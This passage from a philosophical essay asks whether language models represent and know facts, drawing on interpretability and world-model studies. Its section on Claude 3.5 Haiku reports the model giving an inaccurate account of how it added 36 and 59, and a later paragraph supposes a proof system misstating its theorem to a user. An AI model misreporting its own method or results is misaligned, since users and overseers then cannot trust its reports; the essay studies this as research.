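"Hawthorne is the composer" and "the composer is Hawthorne" state the same fact. A network that had stored this fact and could use it freely should be able to start from either the name or the description, so the result suggests a one-way association between phrases. People also recall things more easily in one direction, and find it hard to say the alphabet backwards, for example. But someone who had just learned about Hawthorne would usually recognise his name as the answer, whereas training gave the invented names no advantage as answers.

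Berglund and colleagues noted that a model can answer the reversed question when the original statement is in the prompt. The models can therefore make the inference, but they have difficulty using what training has left in their weights.

The curse also depends on how training presents the facts. Olga Golovneva and colleagues largely removed it in 2024 by also training models on reversed text, with names kept intact. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Shen Nie and colleagues report that a language model trained to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, instead of always predicting the next one, was better than GPT-4o at recalling the previous line of a poem. The original finding therefore holds for a common way of training on a fact stated in one direction, and is not a limit on what networks can represent. It still illustrates why a correct answer to one question is weak evidence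 that a network has the fact and not just the answer.

### Whether the states reach the world or only text

A state in a language model may meet all three conditions and still be about words alone. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this problem in 1990 by pointing out that nobody could learn what words mean from a dictionary in an unknown language, because each definition would lead only to more unknown words. A model trained on text seems to be in the same position.

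*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) turns this worry into an argument with two premises: what someone means by a word depends on their intentions, and language models cannot have the right intentions. If both are true, a model's sentence about Paris means nothing, however useful it is to the reader.

They support the premise about intentions with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see it is a cricket bat. What she said still seems false, so her intention fixed the meaning of "bat" even though the situation suggested another one. They extend the point to all words, since any string of sounds could have meant something else, and a speaker's intention selects which language's conventions apply. For example, a British speaker can use "boot"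 for the back of a car, while a Canadian speaker normally uses it only for footwear.

But Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow an exception, which they think is rare among people. If Sita overheard that a bat was stuck in the window and repeats this without knowing which kind of bat, her words mean what the first speaker meant. Their opponents can reply that language models are always in this position. That reply works best when a model repeats a well-known statement about Paris, and less well when it produces a new sentence with an ambiguous word, because there is no single earlier speaker whose intention could decide what the word means.

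The opposing view draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued that people can refer to Aristotle even if they know little about him and some of their beliefs about him are false. Their use of the name goes back through a chain of speakers to Aristotle. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model trained on human usage can join the chain in the same way.

Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch replies that a model's design can stand in for this intention, since its makers built it to continue existing patterns of use, while Jessica Pepp drops the requirement. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raise a harder case for such views. A model can draw a picture out of typed characters and give part of the picture a name that no human speaker has used before.

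Jumbly Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from Millikan's theory in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024). For Millikan, words have functions because people keep reproducing them when they work. The word "Paris" survives because it has helped speakers and hearers deal with the city. A model that learned from human usage reproduces the word because of that history, so its use of the word can inherit the function. Grindrod applies the theory directly to language and does not require the model to have mental states with content.

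This is a plausible account of why a model's words can be about Paris, but we learn much less from it about the model's inner states. The sentence in the man's atlas is also about Paris, and we don't conclude from this that the atlas represents anything to itself. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) think the same is true of language models, which they say avoid the grounding problem without solving it, by exploiting text that people have already given meaning. They call a model's answer sound if every claim a reader takes it to make is one that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable human sources. A sound answer can therefore be false if the human sources are wrong.

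However, indirect contact with the world still counts as contact. The man has never been to Paris and learned about it from print. Floridi and colleagues can answer that he has walked around other cities and knows first-hand what a city is, while a model trained only on text has no such experience. That difference is real, but it matters to the content of a state only if a theory of content requires first-hand experience.

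On theories that appeal to function, whether a network represents a fact depends on what its training selected for. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it for matching text, whether or not the text is true. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that later stages of training can change this. Companies adjust their models according to people's ratings of the answers, and raters can mark an answer down because it is false. If a rater rejects an answer that gives Lyon as the capital of France, the connections that led to "Paris" survive partly because Paris is the capital, and the state behind that answer acquires the function of matching that fact. On this view, a model can represent the world without a camera or a body.

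But raters reward answers they believe, so where most of them share a mistake, training would favour the mistaken answer. A critic can therefore say that the state's function is to match raters' opinions, much as one could say that the bacterium's magnet merely indicates the local magnetic field. Millikan's approach gives a possible reply when people use the answers. A traveller who relies on the model's answer to book a train to the French capital succeeds because the government sits in that city, whatever the rater believed. The reply is strongest for facts that people check or act on. If training never draws on the results of that use, the reply gives no reason to think that a model's state is about the world and not just about what people write.

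## When a network performs well without representing what it seems to know

The inner board of the Othello network guides its moves. But researchers have also found networks that perform a task well and still fail a test for the knowledge that would seem to explain their success. Such a network may have an ability without any content, as some philosophers think the swimmer does. It may represent something other than what the researchers tested for. Or it may represent what they tested for, and the test may be too poor to detect it.

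### Taxi routes and the map behind them

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride was recorded as a starting intersection, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north" or "south-west". The networks learned to predict the next turn without being given a map. One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of places, and another from routes that wandered at random. Nearly all their turns were legal, and on new trips the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

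A network's legal moves can be weak evidence that it keeps track of anything. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore used a harder test. Two rides that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination can continue in the same ways, and the test checked whether the network treated them alike. The network trained on shortest routes scored only 10%, and the one trained on random routes scored 50%. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the second network's rides. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors to correct rides at the network's error rate, the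 resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors did not seem to explain the result.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map of the streets inside the network trained on random routes, even though it seems to give directions without a coherent representation of them. They identified a pattern of activity for each intersection. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could tell from the activity at least 90% of the time that the taxi was there. They then replaced the pattern for the taxi's actual position with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that would be right from the new position, which it never did without the change.

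The network fails because it keeps the patterns for about 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activity, where they overlap. When a ride has gone on for a long time and the destination is still far away, which rarely happens in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens. The pattern for a different intersection can then become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of rides from the two-route test, 94 of which had failed it. In every pair, the network's activity gave the correct shared intersection for both rides, and the trouble came in the long rides that followed.

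A person who has a good map but has lost their place will also give impossible directions. The analogy is imperfect, because the score on the two-route test rose only from 52% to 69% when Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every turn. Still, the test was a poor way to tell whether this network had a map.

The network trained on shortest routes is different:

| Measure | Shortest routes | Random routes | Source |
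|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the two-route test | 10% | 50% | Vafa and colleagues |
| Valid routes when each turn has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one | 8% | 100% | Vafa and colleagues |
| Intersections that can be read off with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% | Beckmann and colleagues |
| Legal turns for which a probe finds the correct next intersection | 23.5% | 89.2% | Beckmann and colleagues |
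| Error when researchers steer the taxi by its inner compass | 25.8° | 18.1° | Beckmann and colleagues |

The "inner compass" is a pattern of activity that corresponds to the direction of the destination. When researchers set it to a different direction, the taxi goes that way. So even the network with the poor map has a state that carries information and guides its behaviour. This content differs in kind from what Vafa and colleagues tested for, and it resembles the swimmer's sense of where the far wall is. The map may also be better than the table suggests, since in the 2024 study the current intersection could be read correctly in 91% of that network's test examples.

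Training makes a large difference. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) proposed training a network to predict its next inner state as well as the next word, which rewards it for keeping a compact summary of the past. When Beckmann and colleagues applied this method to random taxi routes, the share of turns for which a probe found the correct next intersection rose from 82% to 95% in networks of the same size. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns at once also improves scores on the two-route test.

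### When a failed test counts against content

A failed test is evidence that content is absent only if a network with that content would probably have passed. The network trained on random routes had an accurate map but scored only 50%, so a middling score cannot rule out a map. The test still provides some evidence, because the network with the poorer map did much worse.

Vafa and colleagues gave several language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved every puzzle whose clues settled who sat where. But it scored only 21% on a version of the two-route test, in which different sets of clues left the same seating plans open. The same caution applies to this low score, which could mean either that GPT-4 failed to represent the possible plans or that it represented them but used them unreliably.

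This would make it too easy to attribute content if any failure could be put down to unreliable use. Beckmann and colleagues avoid this problem in the taxi study by explaining particular failures, which provides the kind of evidence for error that the Othello experiments lacked. In about a quarter of the illegal turns in one test, the pattern for a wrong intersection had become the strongest. Removing that pattern cut the probability of an illegal turn by about 55%.

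These turns even fit Stalnaker's view of belief, on which we can tell what someone believes from what they would do if their other beliefs were also true. Many of the turns would have been legal if the taxi had been where the network's activity placed it, so we can describe the network as having a correct map and a false "belief" about the taxi's position. This description does not fit another 29% of the illegal turns, in which the signal was so corrupted that it is doubtful whether the network represented any definite position.

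### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. Its predictions of the next positions were almost perfect. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, because he had discovered that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law that applies to many other problems too. It states that the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

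F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong.

To test whether the network had learned something like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of forces. A network that already relied on the law should need few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. They then used a program that searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. A simple method that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly led to Newton's law every time, so the examples were good enough for a system with the right information.

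The positions given to the network were not enough to determine the force, because the force depends on the planet's mass, and a light planet's mass hardly affects its path around a heavy sun. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test orbit in the extra training. Since the masses stay the same throughout an orbit, the network then had to account only for the changing distance. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses. The resulting formulas were still nonsensical.

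In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps and treated every step as a separate word. The network therefore had to learn that step 3,500 is next to step 3,501, and Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have computed the force.

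They then trained networks on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added so that small errors would not build up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. When a network could use the last 100, probes could read the shape of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but scored only about 0.9 for the forces. When it could use only the last two, probes scored above 0.99 for the forces and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The networks that could use more positions also made better predictions.

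This suggests a different kind of content from what the original test was designed to detect. A network can predict an orbit without using forces by continuing an ellipse, as Kepler did. Similarly, someone who catches balls reliably might do badly if given a few examples and asked to estimate the force on the ball. But Liu and colleagues used only probes and did not test whether the networks use the information the probes detected. They also trained new networks, so their results do not show that the original one represented ellipses.

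Commercial language models can fail in the opposite way. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the force at about ten of them, without labelling these numbers as forces. The models had to fill in the rest, and most of the results were poor. The models could presumably have stated Newton's law, since texts explaining it are common in their training data, but they did not recognise that it applied. They resemble Ryle's chess player, who knows the maxims but does not see when to use them.

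Those models date from 2025. *Unsatz* (2026) tested newer ones as agents that investigate an unfamiliar simulated world and write a program that captures how it works. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of four worlds and GPT-6 Astra in one of four. Claude Fable 5.1 also solved two of four related worlds when given the program from the first investigation, and none without it. The numbers are too small to compare the models or to measure how well they apply a discovery to a new case. But the results show that some current models can find a hidden mechanism and write it down, which is closer to what Newton did than predicting the next position.

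### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A network's description of its own method is another possible test of what it knows. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in 2024, adds two-digit numbers. They built a copy of the model from parts that are easier to interpret and traced how these parts affect one another. They then tested their explanations by changing activity inside the original model.

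When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two pathways in parallel. One adds the numbers roughly, as something near 36 plus something near 60, and gets a sum near 92. The other adds only the last digits, 6 and 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the model answers 95.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But when they traced how it had produced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two pathways as before. They say the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, while training shaped its method of adding without anyone describing that method.

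A skilled swimmer can be wrong about when she breathes, and skilled ball players can wrongly believe that they watch the ball all the way. Similarly, the model's wrong account of how it added 36 and 59 does not count against its ability to add. Carrying the 1, as it described, is a correct way to add these numbers, so the mismatch shows only that the model misreported its own method, not that it lacks facts about numbers. In other cases models report on themselves accurately.

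The model's addition looks like know-how with content. The part that combines a final 6 with a final 9 is like an entry in a memorised table, and the model uses it for much more than sums. For example, it is active when the model completes a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this part with the one for two final 9s, the model changed the year to 1998. This part therefore has a much wider use than Tom's state for the name *a*, but a narrower one than the man's belief about Paris.

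This is a case study of one small model, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Other research suggests that some models do something closer to carrying. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses probes to look for a carry in a model's activity, and treats a digit that is one too low as a sign that the model lost a carry. This assumes that the model otherwise adds each column correctly.

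Writing the steps down changes the situation again. In the experiments in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the model continues a sum set out column by column, with each carry stated in words. The carry is then part of the text the model is working from, so if the model later said that it had carried the 1, it might well be right.

### Learning facts and learning procedures from text

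The model's table entry is more like a remembered fact, while choosing when to add and how to combine the results is more like a skill. A single network may therefore learn in two ways. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* by tracing a model's answers back to the texts it had learned from. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion connection strengths. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest in the world, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7.

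Measuring a document's influence directly would require retraining the model without it and comparing the answers, which is far too expensive. Ruis and colleagues instead estimated mathematically how a small change in each document's weight in training would have affected the answer. They did this for a sample of 5 million documents and looked at the 500 most influential for each question.

For the smaller model, these documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed how to solve a problem of the same type. One type asked for the slope of a line through two points, such as (1, 2) and (3, 8), where the slope is (8 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 3. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included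 some that gave the method as a formula or as computer code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers, whereas answers to the factual questions mostly depended on documents that differed from question to question.

The main weakness is that 5 million documents are only a small part of the models' training data, so the mathematical answers might depend on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained worked steps for many of the arithmetic questions, yet those documents were not among the most influential. But both models are small by current standards, the mathematics was easy, and the study left out the later stages of training.

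If the finding holds, a network learns a fact mainly from texts that state it and a method mainly from texts that show it being used. This resembles the difference between the man with the atlas and a pupil who practises sums. But the finding does not show that only the first kind of learning produces content. A document that gives the formula for a slope states a fact about how to find slopes, and an intellectualist could say that the model learned this fact. We would have to look at the model's inner activity to decide whether it represents the formula or has only acquired the ability to apply it.

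The two kinds of learning may also be hard to separate inside the network. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) tested a change to a model's weights that suppresses memorised material. The model's score on a set of mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions stayed at about 26%. In one problem, the changed model wrote out exactly the same reasoning as before but got the calculation wrong. The change may have damaged a precise mechanism for calculating, or it may have removed memorised sums, which would mean that a model solving a mathematical problem step by step is also recalling facts.

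## Whether language models know anything

A network can represent a fact without knowing it. To count as knowledge, the representation would also have to be true, and the network would have to hold it in something like the way people hold beliefs, and not just by luck. The psychologist Yildirim and the philosopher Paul (2023) start instead with what language models can do. In *From task structures to world models*, they argue that these abilities give the models a kind of knowledge.

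### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Yildirim and Paul say a language model has "instrumental knowledge" if it responds successfully to a wide enough range of prompts, with answers that are often relevant and close to the truth. They think a model can acquire such knowledge by learning to predict the next word, because ordinary text is full of tasks. For example, the words "In summary" usually come before a summary, and neighbouring sentences in two languages suggest a translation. Working out which task the text poses helps the model predict what comes next.

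A system that knows very little about the world could translate between two languages by learning which words and phrases go together, without any idea of what they describe. Yildirim and Paul contrast this with "worldly" knowledge, which a person has when they use a world model to grasp a fact. In their example, people imagine how a ball and a box would move, and see that it is easier to balance the ball on top of the box than the other way round.

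When asked which of the two was easier, GPT-4 gave the right answer ten times out of ten. When asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it was wrong eight times out of ten. One suggested explanation is that the model may have compared how plausible the two phrases were, based on which words tend to occur together, and that this works better for common phrases than for rare ones. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows how a model can give the right answer without grasping the fact.

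### From answering a question to knowing a fact

Yildirim and Paul first define instrumental knowledge by a set of abilities, which makes it sound like know-how. But their glossary defines it as knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. On the glossary's definition, a model with the right general abilities knows a fact, such as that balancing a ball on a box is easier, if it can work it out when asked.

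Philosophers usually hold that someone knows a proposition only if it is true and they believe it with good justification. Yildirim and Paul take such analyses to describe worldly knowledge, and they define instrumental knowledge without mentioning belief or justification. We can test whether the step from ability to factual knowledge is sound by applying the usual conditions to a simple case. Suppose a user asks where in Japan the Koraku-en garden is, and a model answers Okayama.

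The answer is true, so it meets the first condition. The model's reliability might justify the answer, but whether the model is reliable depends on which questions we count. It might nearly always be right about famous gardens but often wrong about obscure ones. It might also confuse Koraku-en with a historic Tokyo garden with almost the same name. Philosophers call the problem of deciding which cases to count the generality problem. It arises for people too, so it is not a special objection to knowledge in language models.

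The condition about belief is harder to assess. If a model's belief, like its instrumental knowledge, consists in what the model is able to do, then the model believes that the garden is in Okayama because it can give that answer. But an audio guide at the garden gate can give the same answer whenever a visitor presses a button marked "Where am I?", and nobody thinks that the audio guide knows where it is. Yildirim and Paul can exclude the audio guide because they require success across a wide range of tasks, and it performs only one. A wide range makes an ability more impressive, but it does not show that the ability concerns gardens as well as words.

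The dancer who unknowingly performed a poem in semaphore suggests a better test. He made the right movements but could not make them when someone asked for the poem. A model that gives the right answer however a user describes the garden can connect the request to the response, which he could not do. GPT-4 failed a test of this kind when it answered correctly for only one of "a sphere on a cube" and "a ball on a box", which mean nearly the same thing. It is therefore more accurate to say that GPT-4 could answer the question when it was put in certain words than that it knew the fact.

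The inference from ability to factual knowledge is therefore sound only for some abilities. Suppose the model also corrects a caption that places Koraku-en in Kyoto, and tells a traveller who wants to see the garden to buy a ticket to Okayama. On Stalnaker's view of belief, this is good evidence that the model believes Koraku-en is in Okayama, since it acts in ways that would serve a variety of purposes if that were true. Yildirim and Paul could instead stipulate that "instrumentally knows" means only "reliably answers". The inference would then need no defence, but someone who thinks that language models know nothing could accept every statement that a model "instrumentally knows" something.

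### Whether the models lack world models

Without world models, language models could not have worldly knowledge. Yildirim and Paul treat worldly knowledge as a matter of degree and leave open how far language models recover world models from text.

They considered the Othello network, in which researchers had recently found an internal representation of the board, and weaker evidence about models trained on ordinary text. Abdou and colleagues compared how language models arrange colour words with how similar the colours look to people. The correlation was only about 0.2, although colours have a simple structure and people often write about them. Patel and Pavlick gave models a few examples from one part of the colour range, such as reds, and found that the models could then name other colours more accurately than chance.

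Yildirim and Paul doubted that the Othello result would carry over to ordinary language. The Othello network had seen millions of games on a small board, whereas nobody can list the basic parts of the world that people write about. A detailed world model may also require a lot of computation. A rough simulation can predict whether a spilled drink will run left or right, but predicting its exact path takes a much finer one. They therefore suggested that training leads a network to model the world only as finely as its common tasks require.

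Later evidence fits this suggestion. Two of the networks trained on taxi rides nearly always made legal turns, but one had an accurate map of the streets and the other had a much poorer one. These small networks do not show how much a commercial model relies on a world model when it answers a question about a garden, but they are a reason not to assume that it has none. If some of its answers depend on one, it may have worldly knowledge of the facts in those answers, by Yildirim and Paul's own definition.

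### The objection that models are tools

In their 2024 letter *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject the idea that language models have knowledge. They point out that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. People know things, and they use maps and abacuses to find their way and to calculate. They think language models are also tools, because a model has no tasks of its own and its answers are true and relevant only by the standards of the people who use it.

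Goddu and colleagues also object to the term "instrumental knowledge". Psychologists normally use it for what people and animals learn about the effects of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Such knowledge helps the rat change what happens. Goddu and colleagues argue that predicting the next word does not help a model do this, however good its predictions become. They imagine someone who sees coloured lights on a wall, repeating in the order green, yellow, red. She can predict that green will follow red without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing the pattern, or what would stop it. They believe that people acquire the concept of a cause by acting on the world and watching others do so.

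The example supports the paper's claim about causes, but not the claim in its title. The woman watching the wall knows that green follows red without knowing where the lights come from. The man with the atlas knows that Paris is the capital of France even if he has no idea how it became the capital. So a system could lack causal understanding and still know many facts.

The comparison with tools doesn't settle whether a language model can know anything, since people breed and train guide dogs for human purposes, and a guide dog can know the way home. Goddu and colleagues would answer that a dog is a living animal with needs, which a language model is not. This is a fair reply, but it rests the conclusion on the model's lack of needs and purposes rather than on its usefulness as a tool. It also leaves open why knowing a fact should require having needs. The best answer is probably that nothing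 is at stake for a system without needs, so its mistakes count as mistakes only for its users. This resembles Hutto and Myin's challenge to explain how an inner state can be wrong at all.

Yildirim and Paul have published a reply to the letter. They can concede much of it without contradicting their original article. They never equated instrumental knowledge with ordinary human knowledge, and they admitted that supposing models recover the causal structure of the world takes "a leap of faith". Goddu and colleagues say there are two more leaps: supposing that a model of something could become the thing it models, and supposing that a language model is an agent. Yildirim and Paul define instrumental knowledge by what a system can do, so they can deny that it requires agency in any richer sense.

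Systems that act have also become harder to describe as mere predictors. In the simulated worlds of *Unsatz*, language models, acting as agents, ran experiments and wrote programs to capture what they found. Such a system changes its surroundings and observes the result, which answers part of the worry about causes, but not the worry that the task belongs to someone else.

### The case for knowledge in the full sense

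In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) take the opposite view, that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They begin with everyday observations. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris". If it attributes *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell and we say that Gareth Evans wrote the book, it accepts the correction.

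Cappelen and Dever then add principles that connect one mental feature with another. They argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers to a variety of questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and that anything that knows something also believes it. Answering a question is also an action, actions require intentions, and intentions require goals. So if we accept that ChatGPT answers questions, we have reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and goals to it. Cappelen and Dever think each inference is reasonable and would take strong evidence to overturn, but they do not claim that the connections hold by definition.

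Cappelen and Dever think we can tell whether a model has beliefs without looking inside it, since people are also black boxes to one another and we easily discover that they have beliefs. They also think a model's mistakes are weak evidence that it has no mind. Children invent things, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they say, but nobody concludes that children have no minds.

This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses language models because of a single silly answer. It is less convincing when the mistakes form a pattern. GPT-4's answers about the sphere and the cube suggest that something other than a belief about balancing produced its answers about the ball and the box. When two people give the same answer, we can usually assume similar causes, because people have similar brains and upbringings. We cannot assume this with language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example,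 gets the same sum as a schoolchild by a different route. Cappelen and Dever deny that research on a model's inner workings can reveal its mental states, but such research did explain why a taxi network with a good map gave impossible directions. Findings from inside a model can therefore strengthen or weaken the evidence from their observations.

Most critics argue that ChatGPT lacks something that knowledge requires. For example, a critic may say that ChatGPT knows nothing because knowledge requires a connection between words and the world, which ChatGPT lacks. Cappelen and Dever reverse such arguments. If ChatGPT knows things, and knowledge requires the connection, then ChatGPT has the connection. Both arguments are valid, so we have to ask whether we are more certain that ChatGPT knows things or that it lacks the connection.

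Cappelen and Dever hold that grounding, or how a model's symbols get their meaning, is not a real problem. Someone could defend this for names such as "Koraku-en" using Kripke's idea that a name's reference is passed along a chain of speakers.

They distinguish two versions of the objection that a model has no body. The first is that a system without a body cannot revise its beliefs in light of evidence from the world. But a model can revise its answer when a user corrects it or when it reads a web page, although the revision may not last beyond the conversation. The second is that a model has no causal connection with the world. But people saw the garden and wrote about it, and their texts shaped the model. The man's atlas connects him with Paris in the same way.

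Cappelen and Dever also hold that language models have evidence that justifies their beliefs. One difficulty is that a model usually cannot identify the texts from which it learned where Koraku-en is. But we still say that a man knows what he learned about Paris from an atlas, even if he has forgotten the atlas. A more serious difficulty is that the man had reason to trust an atlas more than a joke, whereas training on prediction rewards a network for matching both. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* similarly argues that language models pass on what people have written, and that nothing in their training serves the truth-seeking functions of perception or causal inference.

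The same paper notes that children seem to begin by accepting what others tell them, and revise it only when other evidence directly contradicts it. Yet if a teacher tells a child the capital of France, we say the child knows it. So uncritical learning can produce knowledge if the sources are good enough. The later stages of a model's training, in which people mark down false answers, may also make it more sensitive to truth. Doubts about justification therefore seem a weaker reason to deny that models know facts than doubts about whether they have beliefs.

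### Whether a model knows how

Someone who denies that language models know facts might still accept that they know how to do things. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) comes close to this position. It attributes false answers to the model's procedural memory, which produces likely continuations of a text whether or not they are true. On this view, a language model is like the swimmer and not at all like the man with the atlas. But procedural memory does not guarantee know-how.

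If know-how is simply ability, as Glick argues with qualifications, a model that can translate knows how to translate. Ryle set a higher standard and did not count an accurate clock or a well-drilled circus seal as intelligent. Löwenstein's *Know-how as Competence* (2017) builds on Ryle and defines know-how as a complex ability to do well in an activity because an understanding of what it takes guides the performance. On this account, know-how requires ability, understanding and some factual knowledge about the activity, all working together.

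We can apply this to how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model has the ability, because it gets the right answer. It also seems to have some understanding of addition, because it correctly explains how to carry the 1. But researchers found that it had not used the method it described. If nothing else it understands about addition guides its adding, it fails Löwenstein's requirement, despite having both the ability and this apparent understanding. When a model writes down every carry and then works from what it has written, its account of the method helps guide the result. The same model might therefore know how to add when it writes out the steps, but only be able to add when it doesn't.

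Löwenstein also holds that know-how requires responsible control. A model that writes a program, sees it fail a test and fixes the error does part of what Ryle expected of his recruits, who learned to recognise and correct their own mistakes. But Löwenstein connects know-how with beings that care about getting things right, and training may have taught a model to correct mistakes without making it care. It is hard to say whether this difference matters. If caring is a steady tendency to notice and correct mistakes, some models may care in a limited way. If caring requires that something be at stake for the model, Löwenstein's account raises the objection of Goddu and colleagues again.

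Löwenstein accepts that people can loosely say that a machine "knows how" to do something, just as they say that a quiz contestant "knew" the answer when she had poor grounds for it. He leaves open whether machines have genuine know-how. Cappelen and Dever deny that everyday talk about language models is loose in this way, partly because people are less willing to take it back. Someone who says that it is three o'clock will usually admit, if pressed, that it is two minutes to, but people who say that ChatGPT understood their question do not retract it so readily. This shows only that they mean what they say, and they may still be wrong.

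Löwenstein makes factual knowledge a part of know-how, so anyone who accepts his account and denies that language models know facts also has to deny that they know how to do anything. A model could still know many facts and lack know-how because its knowledge does not guide what it does.

### A machine-checked proof

In 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. A much easier theorem shows what such a proof involves. The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², so that, for example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 = 3². The claim is true for *n* = 1. If it is true for some number *n*, then adding the next odd number gives

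*n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)²

so the claim is also true for *n* + 1, and therefore for every whole number from 1 upwards.

Suppose an AI system writes a formal proof of a theorem that was open until now, and a proof checker accepts it. The theorem is true, and a system combined with a checker could hardly be more reliable at producing truths. But much of this reliability comes from the checker. A program that submitted random strings until the checker accepted one would also produce only true theorems, but it would not know how to prove anything.

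If the AI system finds proofs far more often than a random search would, it has an ability. On Löwenstein's account, it knows how to prove theorems only if an understanding of what makes a proof work guides its search. We could look for this understanding by seeing whether the system finds gaps in a proof before the checker does, and whether it repairs a rejected step or just tries again at random. Intellectualists would add that the system must also know a fact about its method, namely that it is a way to prove the theorem.

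Whether the system knows that the theorem is true depends partly on whether it receives and uses the checker's verdict. If it receives the verdict, then relies on the theorem in later proofs and rejects supposed counterexamples, it has at least instrumental knowledge of the theorem. If only the researchers receive the verdict, the system may be just as confident in its failed attempts as in the successful proof. It would then know how to prove the theorem, on a generous view of know-how, but only the researchers would know that the theorem is true.

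A system can also prove one thing and report another. In the proof checker Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 = 0, and the checker will accept a proof that some number equals itself minus one. The proof is correct for that kind of subtraction. But a system could be skilled at proving things in Lean and still mistakenly tell a user that the result holds for ordinary subtraction. It would not fully know the theorem, because knowing a theorem includes knowing what it states.

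Cappelen and Dever's principles imply that a system which finds a proof, explains it and answers questions about it knows both how to prove the theorem and that the theorem is true. Goddu and colleagues have to say that the system knows neither, and that the knowledge belongs to the mathematicians who use it. This is plausible once a mathematician has read the result. Before then, on their view, nobody knows that the theorem is true, just as nobody knows the temperature on an unread thermometer. But unlike a thermometer, the system may already have used its result to prove another theorem. Their view is still consistent, but they need another way to describe what the system gained from the first proof.

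### What philosophers and computer scientists think

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people whether language models know anything. About half of the respondents were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists. The questions were about factual knowledge, not know-how.

| | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
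|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

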